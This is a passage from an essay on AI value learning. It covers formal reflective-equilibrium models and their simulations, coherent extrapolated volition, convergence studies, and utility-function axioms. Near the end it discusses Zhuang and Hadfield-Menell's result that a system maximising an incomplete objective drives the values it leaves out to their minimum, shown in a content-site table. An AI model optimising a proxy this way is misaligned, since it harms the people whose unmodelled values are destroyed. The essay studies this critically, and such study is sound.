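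She ends up with s₂ as her only principle, thinks pushing is wrong, and has no view on whether to flip the switch. If the program had picked s₁ and s₇ instead, similar steps would have led her to s₁, which requires her to push the stranger. Both end points are global optima with a Z of about 0.992, and in both she has given up two of her five initial judgments. A value learner that ran the process once would therefore settle the footbridge case by a random draw. It would do better to follow both paths and report that they lead to different verdicts.

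A single judgment can break the tie. In case D, she starts with the same commitments except that she thinks pushing is not wrong, and s₁ is then the only best theory. Very small differences in Z can also lead her to give up a judgment. Dropping s₃ as a commitment raised Z only from 0.991 to 0.992, but it removed her view on the switch case, where people around the world agree more than in the other two trolley cases.

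### Simulations

Beisbart and colleagues ran the process 500 times on the seven sentences with random initial commitments. It reached a global optimum in 95 percent of runs, and 75 percent of those optima were full equilibria, so about 71 percent of all runs ended in a full equilibrium. In another 500 runs, they used the initial commitments of their four cases and varied the weights at random. The process reached a global optimum in 88 percent of these runs, and 65 percent of those optima were full equilibria, so about 57 percent of the runs ended in a full equilibrium.

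*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compares the original model with three variants in a much larger set of simulations. Freivogel and Cacean generated random arguments for pools of six to nine sentences and tried 36 combinations of weights, which gave 576,000 set-ups. Full equilibria were much rarer than in the first simulations. In the original model, only 11.5 percent of global optima and about 9 percent of end points were full equilibria. One likely reason is that the seven-sentence example has two principles that each directly settle four other sentences, while random arguments may produce no such principle.

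Freivogel and Cacean also found that when the initial commitments were inconsistent, the final commitments were still inconsistent at about 54 percent of the original model's end points. When the initial commitments were consistent, the process made them inconsistent about 4 percent of the time. Repairing fewer than half of the inconsistent starts is a poor record for a method that is supposed to bring a person's views into agreement, though Freivogel and Cacean consider the overall results satisfactory. The record improves if account has more weight than faithfulness. There was also more than one global optimum in 62 percent of set-ups when the scores used squares, as in the original model.

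These results may not apply to realistic moral views, which involve many more sentences. A person can accept, reject or leave open each sentence, so n sentences allow 3ⁿ sets of commitments. Seven sentences allow 2,187. The philosopher Tanja Rechnitzer needed 25 sentences to reconstruct a single well-known article on the trolley problem. With that many, Freivogel and Cacean calculate, the program would have to evaluate about 850 billion sets every time it revised the commitments. Two of their variants evaluate changes to only one sentence at a time, which leaves 50 possible changes. But these variants can get stuck in local optima, and they reached global optima less often as the number of sentences grew.

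### Coherence networks and probabilities

Earlier formal models treated reflective equilibrium as a search for coherence. In Paul Thagard's coherence networks, links show which claims support each other and which conflict, and a program searches for the combination of accepted and rejected claims that best fits those links. Yilmaz, Franco-Watkins and Kroecker's 2017 computational model of reflective equilibrium also focuses on coherence. Beisbart and colleagues object that these models don't compare a person's commitments with a separate theory, and so leave out the back-and-forth that defines the method.

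The objection is fair if the aim is to model what Rawls described in his early work. But Knight discusses a version of reflective equilibrium without principles, based on a brief definition in Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*. In this version, judgments at all levels of generality only have to agree with each other. Coherence networks may suit that version, and may also suit people who don't think a few principles can summarise their moral views.

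In 2024, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén proposed a probabilistic model, which Brun, Betz and Beisbart summarise in *Reflective equilibrium: conception, formalization, application* (2025). In this model, a person has a degree of confidence in each claim, and these degrees must obey the laws of probability. In equilibrium, everything she accepts follows from the most probable comprehensive theory. A comprehensive theory is one that answers all the questions that matter in the context.

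This model represents confidence, which Beisbart and colleagues' model leaves out, and it keeps what a person accepts consistent, because everything follows from one theory. But it describes only the end state, not a procedure for reaching it. Acting on the single most probable theory can also be risky. Suppose a woman gives a probability of 0.4 to a theory that requires pushing the stranger and 0.3 to each of two theories that forbid it. In equilibrium, she could accept that she should push, even though she thinks pushing is 60 percent likely to be wrong. A value learner would do better to keep all three probabilities.

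### The charge of conservatism

The philosopher Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that reflective equilibrium seems to be no more than a "re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, as the swapped weights in case B illustrate. If faithfulness has all the weight, the person never changes her mind. If it has none, her initial commitments make no difference to which combinations are best, and every theory with a single principle is a global optimum once she has adjusted her commitments to fit it.

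The effect is clearest in the variants that leave out the square, so that account is 1 − d/N and faithfulness is 1 − e/N. Each sentence then contributes separately to the score. Changing an unsupported commitment to fit the theory raises the score by w_A/N through account and lowers it by at most w_F/N through faithfulness. Freivogel and Cacean prove that if account has more weight than faithfulness, every global optimum is a full equilibrium. If faithfulness has more weight, the person keeps all her initial commitments at every global optimum, including any contradictions among them. With the square, the shift between these outcomes is gradual. But Freivogel and Cacean point out that the square is unmotivated, so even the choice between a gradual and an abrupt shift is arbitrary.

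In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel compares the model with two procedures designed to be conservative. One finds the smallest set of principles behind a person's initial commitments and then fits the commitments to what those principles imply. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random. The comparison measured how far people moved from their initial views, how often contradictions remained, and how simple the final principles were. Across 11,250 set-ups, the model generally did better than these procedures with one of two settings of the weights, and no better, or worse, with the other. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is not too conservative, because it does well when account and systematicity have a lot of weight. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that some settings avoid the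 problem. It also doesn't show that people moved in the right direction, since someone can move far from their initial views and still end up with a different prejudice.

Changing the weights also can't correct a prejudice that is already systematic. Suppose someone believes that outsiders don't matter, and all his other commitments follow from this one principle. If he adopts it as his theory and accepts everything it implies, account, systematicity and faithfulness are all 1, so Z is 1 whatever the weights are. The weights matter only when a person's commitments conflict or don't fit a simple theory, so they can help only with inconsistent prejudices.

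### Choosing the weights

The informal method doesn't specify the weights. Beisbart and colleagues consider three ways to choose them. Proponents could treat particular weights as part of the method and find them by adjusting the model until its results match their expectations, but this would build in their own views about how much a person ought to change her mind. The weights could instead depend on the topic, which would require a further theory of which topics call for which weights. Or each person could choose her own, though Beisbart and colleagues admit that the method might then seem arbitrary. Someone could protect a prejudice, for example, by giving more weight to faithfulness.

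A value learner might estimate the weights from how a person has revised her views in the past. If she usually gives up a judgment about a case when it conflicts with a simple principle, she probably gives faithfulness little weight. This would make the target more personal and less arbitrary. But the estimated weights would describe how she actually revises her views, and she might think she gives in to simple principles too easily.

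Defenders can reply that they have still answered the charge of vagueness, because the model shows that the method can be stated precisely and without contradiction. It also shows exactly which numbers they and their critics disagree about. Beisbart and Brun add that a general theory of justification doesn't have to settle every question. Reliabilism, the view that beliefs are justified if they come from a reliable process, doesn't specify which processes are reliable, and few people think this makes it empty. This is a reasonable defence of reflective equilibrium as a philosophical theory, but it is less helpful to a programmer, who can't run the model without choosing the weights.

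### Who writes the sentences

Someone also has to supply the sentence pool and the arguments before the process starts. The program cannot invent a principle, so the outcome depends on which principles are in the pool. Suppose someone adds an eighth sentence to case C: "Save the larger number, but never by laying hands on anyone, and never kill one person to save only one." This implies all five of the woman's initial judgments, so she could adopt it as her only principle, give up nothing and reach a Z of 1. The tie would disappear, and she would have no reason to change her mind about the switch, the loop or the footbridge.

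The eighth sentence looks tailored to her judgments, but the model counts it as one principle because it doesn't represent the internal structure of sentences. Beisbart and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest leaving complicated principles out of the pool. Whoever compiles the pool then has to decide which principles are too complicated. Someone who thinks physical force matters morally could fairly point out that s₂ also has two parts.

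Systematicity has a related flaw. Every theory with one principle scores 1, so "one should flip the switch" scores the same as "always act so that the fewest people die". In practice, the broader principle usually scores higher on account, because it fits more of a person's commitments. Freivogel and Cacean looked for a better measure, but none they considered met all six of their criteria.

### Background theories

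Wide reflective equilibrium gives defenders a further answer to the charge of conservatism, because it also tests a person's views against background theories. The formal model is narrow because it includes only commitments and a theory of the topic. Beisbart and colleagues suggest two ways to widen it. The list of arguments could include those that are valid only if the background theories are true, or the program could hold a background theory fixed and forbid the person to contradict it.

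Either change would help against prejudices that rest on factual mistakes. A background theory from biology would contradict the man who thinks outsiders don't matter if his reason is that they can't suffer, but not if he simply gives them no weight.

Beisbart and Brun suggest that background theories should also cover the reliability of different sources of commitments, including intuition, memory and perception. A psychological theory of moral intuitions could then give a person a reason to distrust some of her own. Beisbart and Brun prefer this to Rawls's approach of filtering judgments in advance, because a filter needs a justification too. Critics have objected, for example, that excluding judgments made in distress assumes an answer to a moral question.

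The model as it stands cannot represent this kind of doubt, because a sentence can only be accepted, rejected or left open. A theory that explains away the reaction to the footbridge weakens the support for s₆ without implying that s₆ is false. One solution is to give each commitment its own weight. Suppose a background theory leads the woman in case C to halve every penalty for a mismatch with s₆, in both account and faithfulness. The tie then disappears, and she always ends up with s₁ and has to push. If she instead halves the weight of her judgment about the loop, she always ends up with s₂. She may learn from the background theory which judgment to trust less, but probably not how much less.

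Background theories also need justification. Beisbart and Brun think this justification should come from reflective equilibrium too, so that a person's view of a topic and her view of her own reliability ultimately support each other. This support risks being circular.

### The independence constraint

Norman Daniels, the philosopher who did most to develop wide reflective equilibrium, proposed an independence constraint, which requires background theories to have some support other than the moral judgments that already support the principles. Otherwise the theories add nothing to a narrow equilibrium.

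Knight describes someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle of justice that says so. This person then defends the principle with two background theories. The first is that nobody should be badly off except through their own free choice, and the second is that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together the theories support the principle, but the person's only reason for believing the second is the original conviction, so the principle has no more support than before.

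The same thing could happen on the footbridge. Suppose the woman thinks her reaction to pushing is unreliable, and her only evidence is that it conflicts with s₁. She accepts s₁ because it fits her judgments about the switch, the loop and the drowning people. If she gives less weight to s₆ as a result, she counts those judgments twice. An experiment showing that her reaction changes with the wording of the case would be independent evidence.

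Critics disagree about whether the constraint is useful. D. W. Haslett objected that it encourages people to hold back some of their judgments to use later in support of a background theory. Knight replies that this would not work, because a judgment that supports the principles does so whether or not the person sets it aside. Michael DePaul thinks the constraint is unnecessary, because anyone who invented background beliefs to suit their moral judgments would not be following the method. But people can reason in a circle without noticing. Daniels's main concern was that a principle might fit a person's judgments only by accident, and DePaul answers that testing it on enough cases would reveal this. Margaret Holmgren suggests using both the constraint and more cases, which seems sensible, since more cases from the same person may repeat the same bias.

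A program could enforce the constraint only if it recorded what supports each background theory. Beisbart and colleagues' model takes its arguments as given, so a designer would have to add that record.

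## Whether reflection leads to one answer

In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, an early random choice could determine whether a woman concluded that she must push the stranger or that she must not. An AI acting for all of humanity would face this problem on a much larger scale, because it would start from billions of people with different views. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for such an AI, depends on people agreeing about at least some things after they reflect. Nobody can observe that agreement in advance, but philosophers have begun to use computer simulations to test whether reflection leads people to agree.

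### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) distinguishes what people decide from what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants, as distinct from what he asks for, his volition. Extrapolating it means working out what Fred would choose if he knew more or had thought for longer.

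For humanity, the target is what we would wish for if:

- We knew more. Fred would ask for box B.
- We thought faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a much simpler way after another week of thought.
- We were more the people we wished we were. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which Fred himself believes never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI doesn't count it as part of his volition.
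- We had grown up farther together. People change by dealing with each other, so the AI should not extrapolate each person as if they made all their decisions alone in a padded cell.

Four more clauses limit how the AI uses the result:

- The extrapolation converges rather than diverges. If the future depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet, the AI leaves the options open.
- Our wishes cohere rather than interfere. The AI acts on wishes that many people share and few strongly oppose. A strong, clear preference of 10 percent of people might block a weak, confused preference of 60 percent.
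- It extrapolates as we wish it to. The AI counts only the desires that people would want it to count.
- It interprets the result as we wish it to. The AI can rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want that.

This goes well beyond reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises her judgments and principles but keeps her ordinary abilities. It also has a different purpose. Yudkowsky hoped the AI would discover which common practices future people will regard as crimes, as people now regard slavery, and he did not want programmers to make their own moral views permanent.

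### Where wishes diverge

Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong when an AI extrapolates someone's volition. Spread means the result is unpredictable. Muddle means it contradicts itself, as when someone would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

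All three should make the AI more cautious, but more so about steering people towards an outcome than about preventing one. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the result is too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem open, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

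Yudkowsky partly changed his mind within two days of writing these rules. He thought that if the AI started with a requirement for compromise, people might never agree on how to remove it. He now saw the rules about agreement as suggestions for a society people might like to live in, which the starting procedure didn't need to include.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki page on the proposal, gives a simpler answer. People probably agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips, but not about pizza toppings, so the AI should protect them from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If the AI found no agreement even about the paperclips, its designers would probably have chosen a silly extrapolation method and should reconsider it.

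This reply is reasonable in the paperclip case, but it makes the assumption of convergence hard to refute. If designers revise the procedure whenever it fails to produce agreement, they will eventually find one that does. Arbital recognises part of this danger, warning that the version that passed after a dozen attempts would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

### Why Yudkowsky set it aside

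Yudkowsky still treats coherent extrapolated volition as the ideal target for a superintelligence that its designers could align perfectly, but no longer as a target for the first such system. According to Arbital, it requires an AI to pursue an open-ended mission on its own, which is harder to make safe than a limited task. The goal is also self-referential, since the AI has to work out how people would want it to extrapolate them. Even terms such as "know more" are complicated and depend on values, so the AI would first have to learn what its designers meant by them. Getting all this right at the first attempt seems unlikely. The page recommends first building a system for limited tasks and leaving coherent extrapolated volition for people to agree to try later. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky added that it probably wasn't a good idea for people at the present level of human intelligence to attempt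 it at all.

These reasons are mostly about engineering and don't include a lack of convergence. But the page acknowledges that different people's extrapolated wishes would probably conflict in some ways.

### Ideal advisors

Philosophers had similar ideas before anyone proposed building them into a machine. According to ideal-advisor theories, what is good for a person, or what she ought to do, is what a fully informed and rational version of herself would want for her. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* similarly holds that when we ask what is "right", we are asking what our own decision-making would lead to if we extended it, for example by knowing more.

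In such theories, the advisor's verdict can be what makes something right or only evidence of what is right. If two ideal versions of the woman on the footbridge disagree about pushing, then on the first view no further fact could settle the matter. On the second view, at least one of them is mistaken, and a value learner would need some other way to find out which.

A known problem is that an ideal advisor may have little in common with the person it advises. A commenter on Arbital discusses the philosopher David Sobel's objection that a perfect self might find the ordinary self's life so inferior that it recommends death. The commenter suggests limiting the advisor to knowledge and skills the person could acquire with enough time, so that it sees the person as misinformed rather than hopeless. This probably helps, but "enough time" could still mean a thousand years. An advisor that must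 know what many different lives are like also has to learn about them in some order, and the order could affect which life it prefers.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the more general problem that there are many ways to specify an idealised self. The woman could learn the facts about trolley deaths from statistics or by meeting the families. She could reflect alone or with friends, for a week or a century, and with or without her horror of violence. The resulting versions of her may disagree, and she can't ask her idealised self which one to trust without first choosing an idealised self to ask.

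Yudkowsky's clause about extrapolating people as they would wish to be extrapolated has the same difficulty. He accepts that programmers must supply a starting procedure and that different starting procedures might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. Describing idealisation more carefully would not remove this problem, because choosing between careful descriptions is partly a moral decision.

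### Ten agents and one rule

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that people can follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and still reach different conclusions, because they start from different judgments. They add that one might well object to this, since a good method should bring rational people's views closer together over time. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), Baumgaertner and Lassiter used a simulation to show that even people with the same starting point can end up with different views.

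Each of the ten agents sorts cases into those it accepts and those it rejects. A case is a string of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 cases. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of features in which another case may differ and still fall under the rule. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When the rule and an intuition conflict, the agent can change the central case, change the tolerance, drop the intuition or postpone the case. A postponed case eventually returns without its intuition.

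A simplified trolley example shows how this leads people to different answers. It describes each case by four features: the act saves more people than it kills, the death is a side effect, nobody uses bodily force, and there is no other way to save the five. The switch case has all four. Suppose several women share a rule that accepts the switch case and any case that differs from it in at most one feature. They therefore accept the loop case, which differs only in that the death is a means. They also all have the intuition that pushing the stranger off the footbridge is acceptable, but their rule does not accept it, because the death is a means and the push uses bodily force. They then consider a new case, in which someone uses force and causes a death as a side effect, although there was another way to save the five.

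| How she resolves the conflict | Her rule afterwards | Footbridge | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the central case | Loop, one difference allowed | Accepts | Rejects |
| Changes the tolerance | Switch, two differences allowed | Accepts | Accepts |
| Drops the intuition | Switch, one difference allowed | Rejects | Rejects |
| Postpones the case | Switch, one difference allowed | Undecided for now | Rejects |

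The women began with the same rule and the same intuitions, but after one conflict they have three different rules. Each choice also affects which conflicts they face later. The outcome therefore depends on the steps taken as well as the starting point, which is called path dependence.

In the simulation, agents who started with different rules reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Agents who started with the same rule agreed more, but they diverged as the number of intuitions grew, because each intuition could create another conflict. Those who usually changed their tolerance stayed closer together than those who usually changed their central case, since there are fewer tolerances to choose from. The agents agreed well only when they also considered the cases in the same order, ranked the features the same way, had the same number of intuitions and shared a preferred way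 of resolving conflicts. Even then, a little randomness in how they resolved conflicts could lead them to different equilibria.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that their simplifications favour reaching equilibrium, so real people should do no better. This argument is convincing for individuals but less so for groups. Their agents can never revise an earlier verdict, which guarantees that each one reaches equilibrium but also makes early accidents permanent. The agents never talk to each other, and nothing rewards them for finding a simple rule. They count as agreeing only if their final rules are identical, but this strict standard doesn't explain their disagreement, because most of the final rules were not close to identical.

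The agents' intuitions were also mostly random, so additional ones often added conflict rather than information. In one variation, agents could intuitively accept a case only if it had a certain key feature. This restriction helped only when agents had intuitions about roughly a tenth of the cases or fewer. The form of the rules may partly explain this. A rule that tolerates even one difference must accept some cases without the key feature, so the agents had no useful way to adopt the principle behind their own intuitions, whereas real people could state it.

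### Convergence in the formal model

A second simulation produced more favourable results. Freivogel's *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023) used Beisbart and colleagues' model, which scores theories and commitments on account, systematicity and faithfulness. Freivogel generated 13,000 sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points.

Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77 percent of these led to exactly one. So a person who could reach a full equilibrium usually had only one answer. But among the 2,444 pairs in which each person had exactly one full equilibrium, only 27 percent reached the same one.

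People's views were closer together on average after reflection. Two people's views are compatible if combining them produces no contradiction, and the share of compatible pairs rose from 7 percent to 31 percent. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the rise in compatibility came from people resolving contradictions in their own views more than from moving towards each other, because anyone whose own views are inconsistent automatically counts as incompatible with everyone else. Reflection also drove some people apart, and 17 percent of the pairs that started out compatible ended up incompatible.

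The results depend on the weights, as three of Freivogel's settings show:

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Pairs with the same end point | Compatible pairs, before and after | Median number of distinct end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 22 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 55 |

The last column comes from a separate test with 30 sets of arguments, in which Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting points. With his main weights, in the middle row, a median of 870 starting points reached a full equilibrium, and these led to only 22 different equilibria. He concludes that reflective equilibrium does not let people justify just anything.

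Freivogel attributes much of the agreement to systematicity, which favours simple, far-reaching theories and so leaves fewer to choose from. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents have no such preference, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. But people who all prefer simple theories can come to agree whether or not those theories are right. Freivogel also considered only full equilibria, which left out nearly half of the starting points in the main test. He did this to find out whether the method's best results still diverge, and found that they do.

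In the smaller test, for every sentence in every set of arguments, some people ended up accepting it and others accepting its negation, so an AI that acts only where everyone agrees would have had nothing to act on. This shows that reflection alone can't be relied on to create agreement. Humanity might still agree on some things, because real people's views are not random and many of them overlap from the start.

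### Accepting several answers

Freivogel replies to Kelly and McGrath that we should expect several justified views rather than one. The philosopher Michael DePaul likewise expects wide reflective equilibrium to leave a small number of significantly different moral views. Yudkowsky doesn't mind which end point the AI reaches if several are stable and people would be happy living with any of them.

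This reply works well when the differences are minor, like those between pizza toppings. It is less helpful in the footbridge case, where one equilibrium requires the woman to push and another forbids it. An AI acting for her could respond to the disagreement by leaving the decision to her, which seems right when there is time to ask.

People may also agree on part of morality while disagreeing about the rest. Rawls hoped that citizens with different moral doctrines could each accept the same conception of justice for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. Lohse (2024) tested this in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, using 70,000 runs of a variant of the formal model with four moral doctrines, twelve particular judgments and one conception of justice. On average, people accepted the conception in about 35 percent of runs. Acceptance rose to 74.5 percent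 if all four doctrines implied the conception, and nobody accepted it if none of the doctrines had any logical connection to it.

The last result is partly due to the simulation's setup, because nobody in it started with judgments about justice that could directly support the conception. Lohse suggests adding such judgments and treats the present figures as a benchmark. The study still suggests that people may not adopt a shared view that their doctrines merely tolerate.

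### People who talk to each other

In both main simulations, each agent reflects alone. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared their rules and verdicts would converge faster and more reliably, but they have not tested this. They point to courts, where judges follow earlier decisions, so one judge's solution to a conflict limits how later judges can rule. Freivogel cites a related idea from Scanlon and Folke Tersman, that learning that someone else disagrees should itself disturb a person's equilibrium and make her think again.

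The reply matters for coherent extrapolated volition because one clause of that proposal requires the AI to model people growing up together, so simulations of isolated agents don't test the whole proposal.

However, people can also converge because some have more influence than others. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect influential agents to reduce the number of equilibria, and they mention that teachers often tell students which verdict on a thought experiment is most widely accepted. The philosopher John Turri similarly thinks that Edmund Gettier, in his famous paper on knowledge, did more to tell readers what their intuition should be than to test it. An AI that extrapolated human conversation would have to decide which influences to include. Leaving out lies and threats is easy to justify, but leaving out charisma or the wish to fit in is harder because they are part of how people ordinarily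 learn from each other.

### When to stop

An AI also needs a rule for when to stop reflecting. The formal models stop when the person's views no longer conflict, or when no change would improve the score. Stuart Armstrong objects that self-consistency is a poor signal of when to stop. A process that removes contradictions will halt at the first consistent set of views it reaches, which can be far from anything the person cares about.

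In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, some agents kept lowering their tolerance until their rule accepted no cases, not even its own central case. These agents are consistent, and so is a person who resolves every moral conflict by no longer judging anything permissible. So although a contradiction is a good reason to keep reflecting, consistency doesn't show that the reflection went well.

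Limiting reflection to a modest distance from a person's present views would prevent the worst of this. Yudkowsky recommends a similar limit for humans helping each other. Someone helping a friend, Fred, should act on what Fred would want only as far as Fred would readily agree, and should accept his disagreement if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky's reason is that people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering for each other's own good.

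He didn't apply the same limit to an AI, partly because it would also block moral progress. He asked how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. An AI that stayed close to their views would have preserved some of their worst errors.

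Yudkowsky also considers a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The judge could prevent a disaster but might also veto an improvement, because he thinks even a good future would contain something that horrifies us. Distance may be best used as in his cheesecake example, where the AI needs a short distance before it pushes people towards something but will hold back at a longer one. But in the footbridge case, holding back leaves five people to die, so this asymmetry is not neutral either.

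### Simulated deliberation

Language models make some of this easier to try. The online post *Alignment* discusses using a language model to predict what an AI's user would have wanted, and having the AI do that. One commenter replied that this reinvents coherent extrapolated volition for a single person.

A more serious problem, raised in another comment, is that a language model learns to predict text, and nobody has written down what they would really think after a thousand years of reflection. Any such account on the internet is invented, so a model that predicts text well would produce a convincing invention. A more capable model's invention would be more convincing without being more accurate. Further training could reduce the problem for short reflections, because researchers can record what real people think before and after a day of discussion. It would help much less with long reflections,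 for which no such record exists.

There is still little evidence on simulated deliberation. Levine and colleagues' experiment with simulated negotiations did not test whether real neighbours or colleagues would have reached the same agreements. Small errors, such as a bias towards answering "no", could also accumulate in a long simulated discussion, because each step starts from the previous step's conclusions.

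A designer could measure some of this by running the same deliberation many times with the arguments in different orders. If the woman's simulated self sometimes pushes the stranger and sometimes refuses, the AI has found what Yudkowsky calls spread and should not act as if the question had one answer. If every run gives the same answer, the result is more stable, but the runs may share the biases of the one model that produced them. A better test would compare the runs with what the woman herself thinks after hearing the same arguments.

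## Turning moral intuitions into a utility function

Even a perfect record of what a person would think after reflection might not be enough to determine how an AI should act. Most designs for value learners give the AI a utility function to maximise, and a set of judgments can be turned into a utility function only if the judgments have a certain structure. Real moral judgments often lack that structure. People leave many options uncompared and sometimes make contradictory judgments. They may also rank some values strictly above others, and they rarely have a stable rate for trading one good against another.

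### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described the required structure in 1944. They considered preferences over lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities, and imposed four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every risk of it, however small.
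- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function u. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, so au + b describes the same preferences for any a > 0.

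Ordinary ideas of fairness conflict with independence. Suppose two patients, Ann and Bea, have equal claims to one kidney, and a doctor is indifferent about which patient receives it. Independence implies that the doctor should also be indifferent between giving it to Bea and tossing a coin. Many people would rather toss the coin, because it gives both patients a chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised this problem in 1967. A defender of the axioms can reply that "Bea gets the kidney after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Bea gets the kidney because the doctor picked her". This removes the conflict, but the utility function then has to cover how each outcome came about, so the learner needs judgments about many more outcomes.

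### Options that a person cannot compare

Suppose a person has compared twenty policies in ten separate pairs, so that each policy appears in one pair. There are 20! ways to rank twenty policies, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and each comparison rules out half of those that remain. Ten comparisons therefore leave 20!/2¹⁰, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁵, complete rankings that agree with everything she has said. She could rank all twenty with 62 well-chosen comparisons, but only if she has an answer to each one.

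Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give an example of someone who may not have a utility function. She must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. Improving one option slightly tests whether they are equal to her. If they were, a slightly higher salary abroad should persuade her to move, but it may well make no difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people lacked a preference between options they did not regard as equally good.

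A set of utility functions can represent preferences with gaps. The rule is that

A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in the set.

For example, one function might give staying 10, moving 5 and moving with a higher salary 6, while another gives them 4, 9 and 10. Both functions rank moving with the higher salary above moving without it, so she prefers it. They differ on whether staying is better than moving, so she has no preference between staying and either version of moving. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that preferences over lotteries can be represented this way even without completeness, if they satisfy the other axioms, with a suitable version of continuity.

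Some decision theorists argue that such gaps are irrational because other people could exploit them. Suppose she has the higher-salary offer. She has no preference between it and staying, so she might swap it for staying, and then swap staying for the lower-salary offer, which leaves her worse off than when she started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. The reply seems sufficient, so an AI meant to represent her faithfully has no reason to fill her gaps merely to make her rational.

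### Leaving out something that matters

A designer who needs a single utility function might choose one that agrees with every comparison a person has made. Dearnaley's proposal in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* permits this for evolved intuitions. However, the chosen function may ignore something the person cares about but was never asked about.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a robot maximises such an incomplete function. People value several attributes of the world, but the robot's function covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The paper proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its function is at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were any higher, the robot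 could lower it and use the freed resources to raise one that its function includes.

In their example, the designers of a content site care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site has a score for each, and its true value is the sum of the four scores, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The site's algorithm maximises only ad revenue and the quality of engagement. The table shows what could happen if no score can fall below zero and the site starts out diverse and friendly.

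| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | What the algorithm maximises | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The algorithm improves the site at first, which could easily convince the designers that it works.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find conditions under which the loss has no limit. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that these conditions exclude every utility function that limits how bad things can get, and that the size of the loss depends on how far the missing attributes can fall. If the site had started with 2 on every score, for example, the algorithm would have raised its true value from 8 to 14.1. Neth instead proposes the condition that some missing attribute is currently above its minimum, and that letting it fall to the minimum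 would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. Maximising the incomplete function would then eventually leave things worse than they are now. This condition seems plausible for attributes such as political freedom, but we can't tell from it how soon the damage would begin.

### Judgments that form a cycle

Asking about more cases can also show that a person's comparisons contradict each other. The best-known examples concern populations of different sizes, such as the mere addition paradox, which Derek Parfit described and named in 1984. In this version, any life with a welfare above 0 is worth living.

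| Population | Members | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 |
| A+ | The same 1,000 people at 100, and 1,000 others at 50 | 150,000 |
| B | 2,000 people at 80 | 160,000 |

A+ doesn't seem worse than A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has more welfare and divides it equally. So if every pair is comparable and the ordering is transitive, B is better than A.

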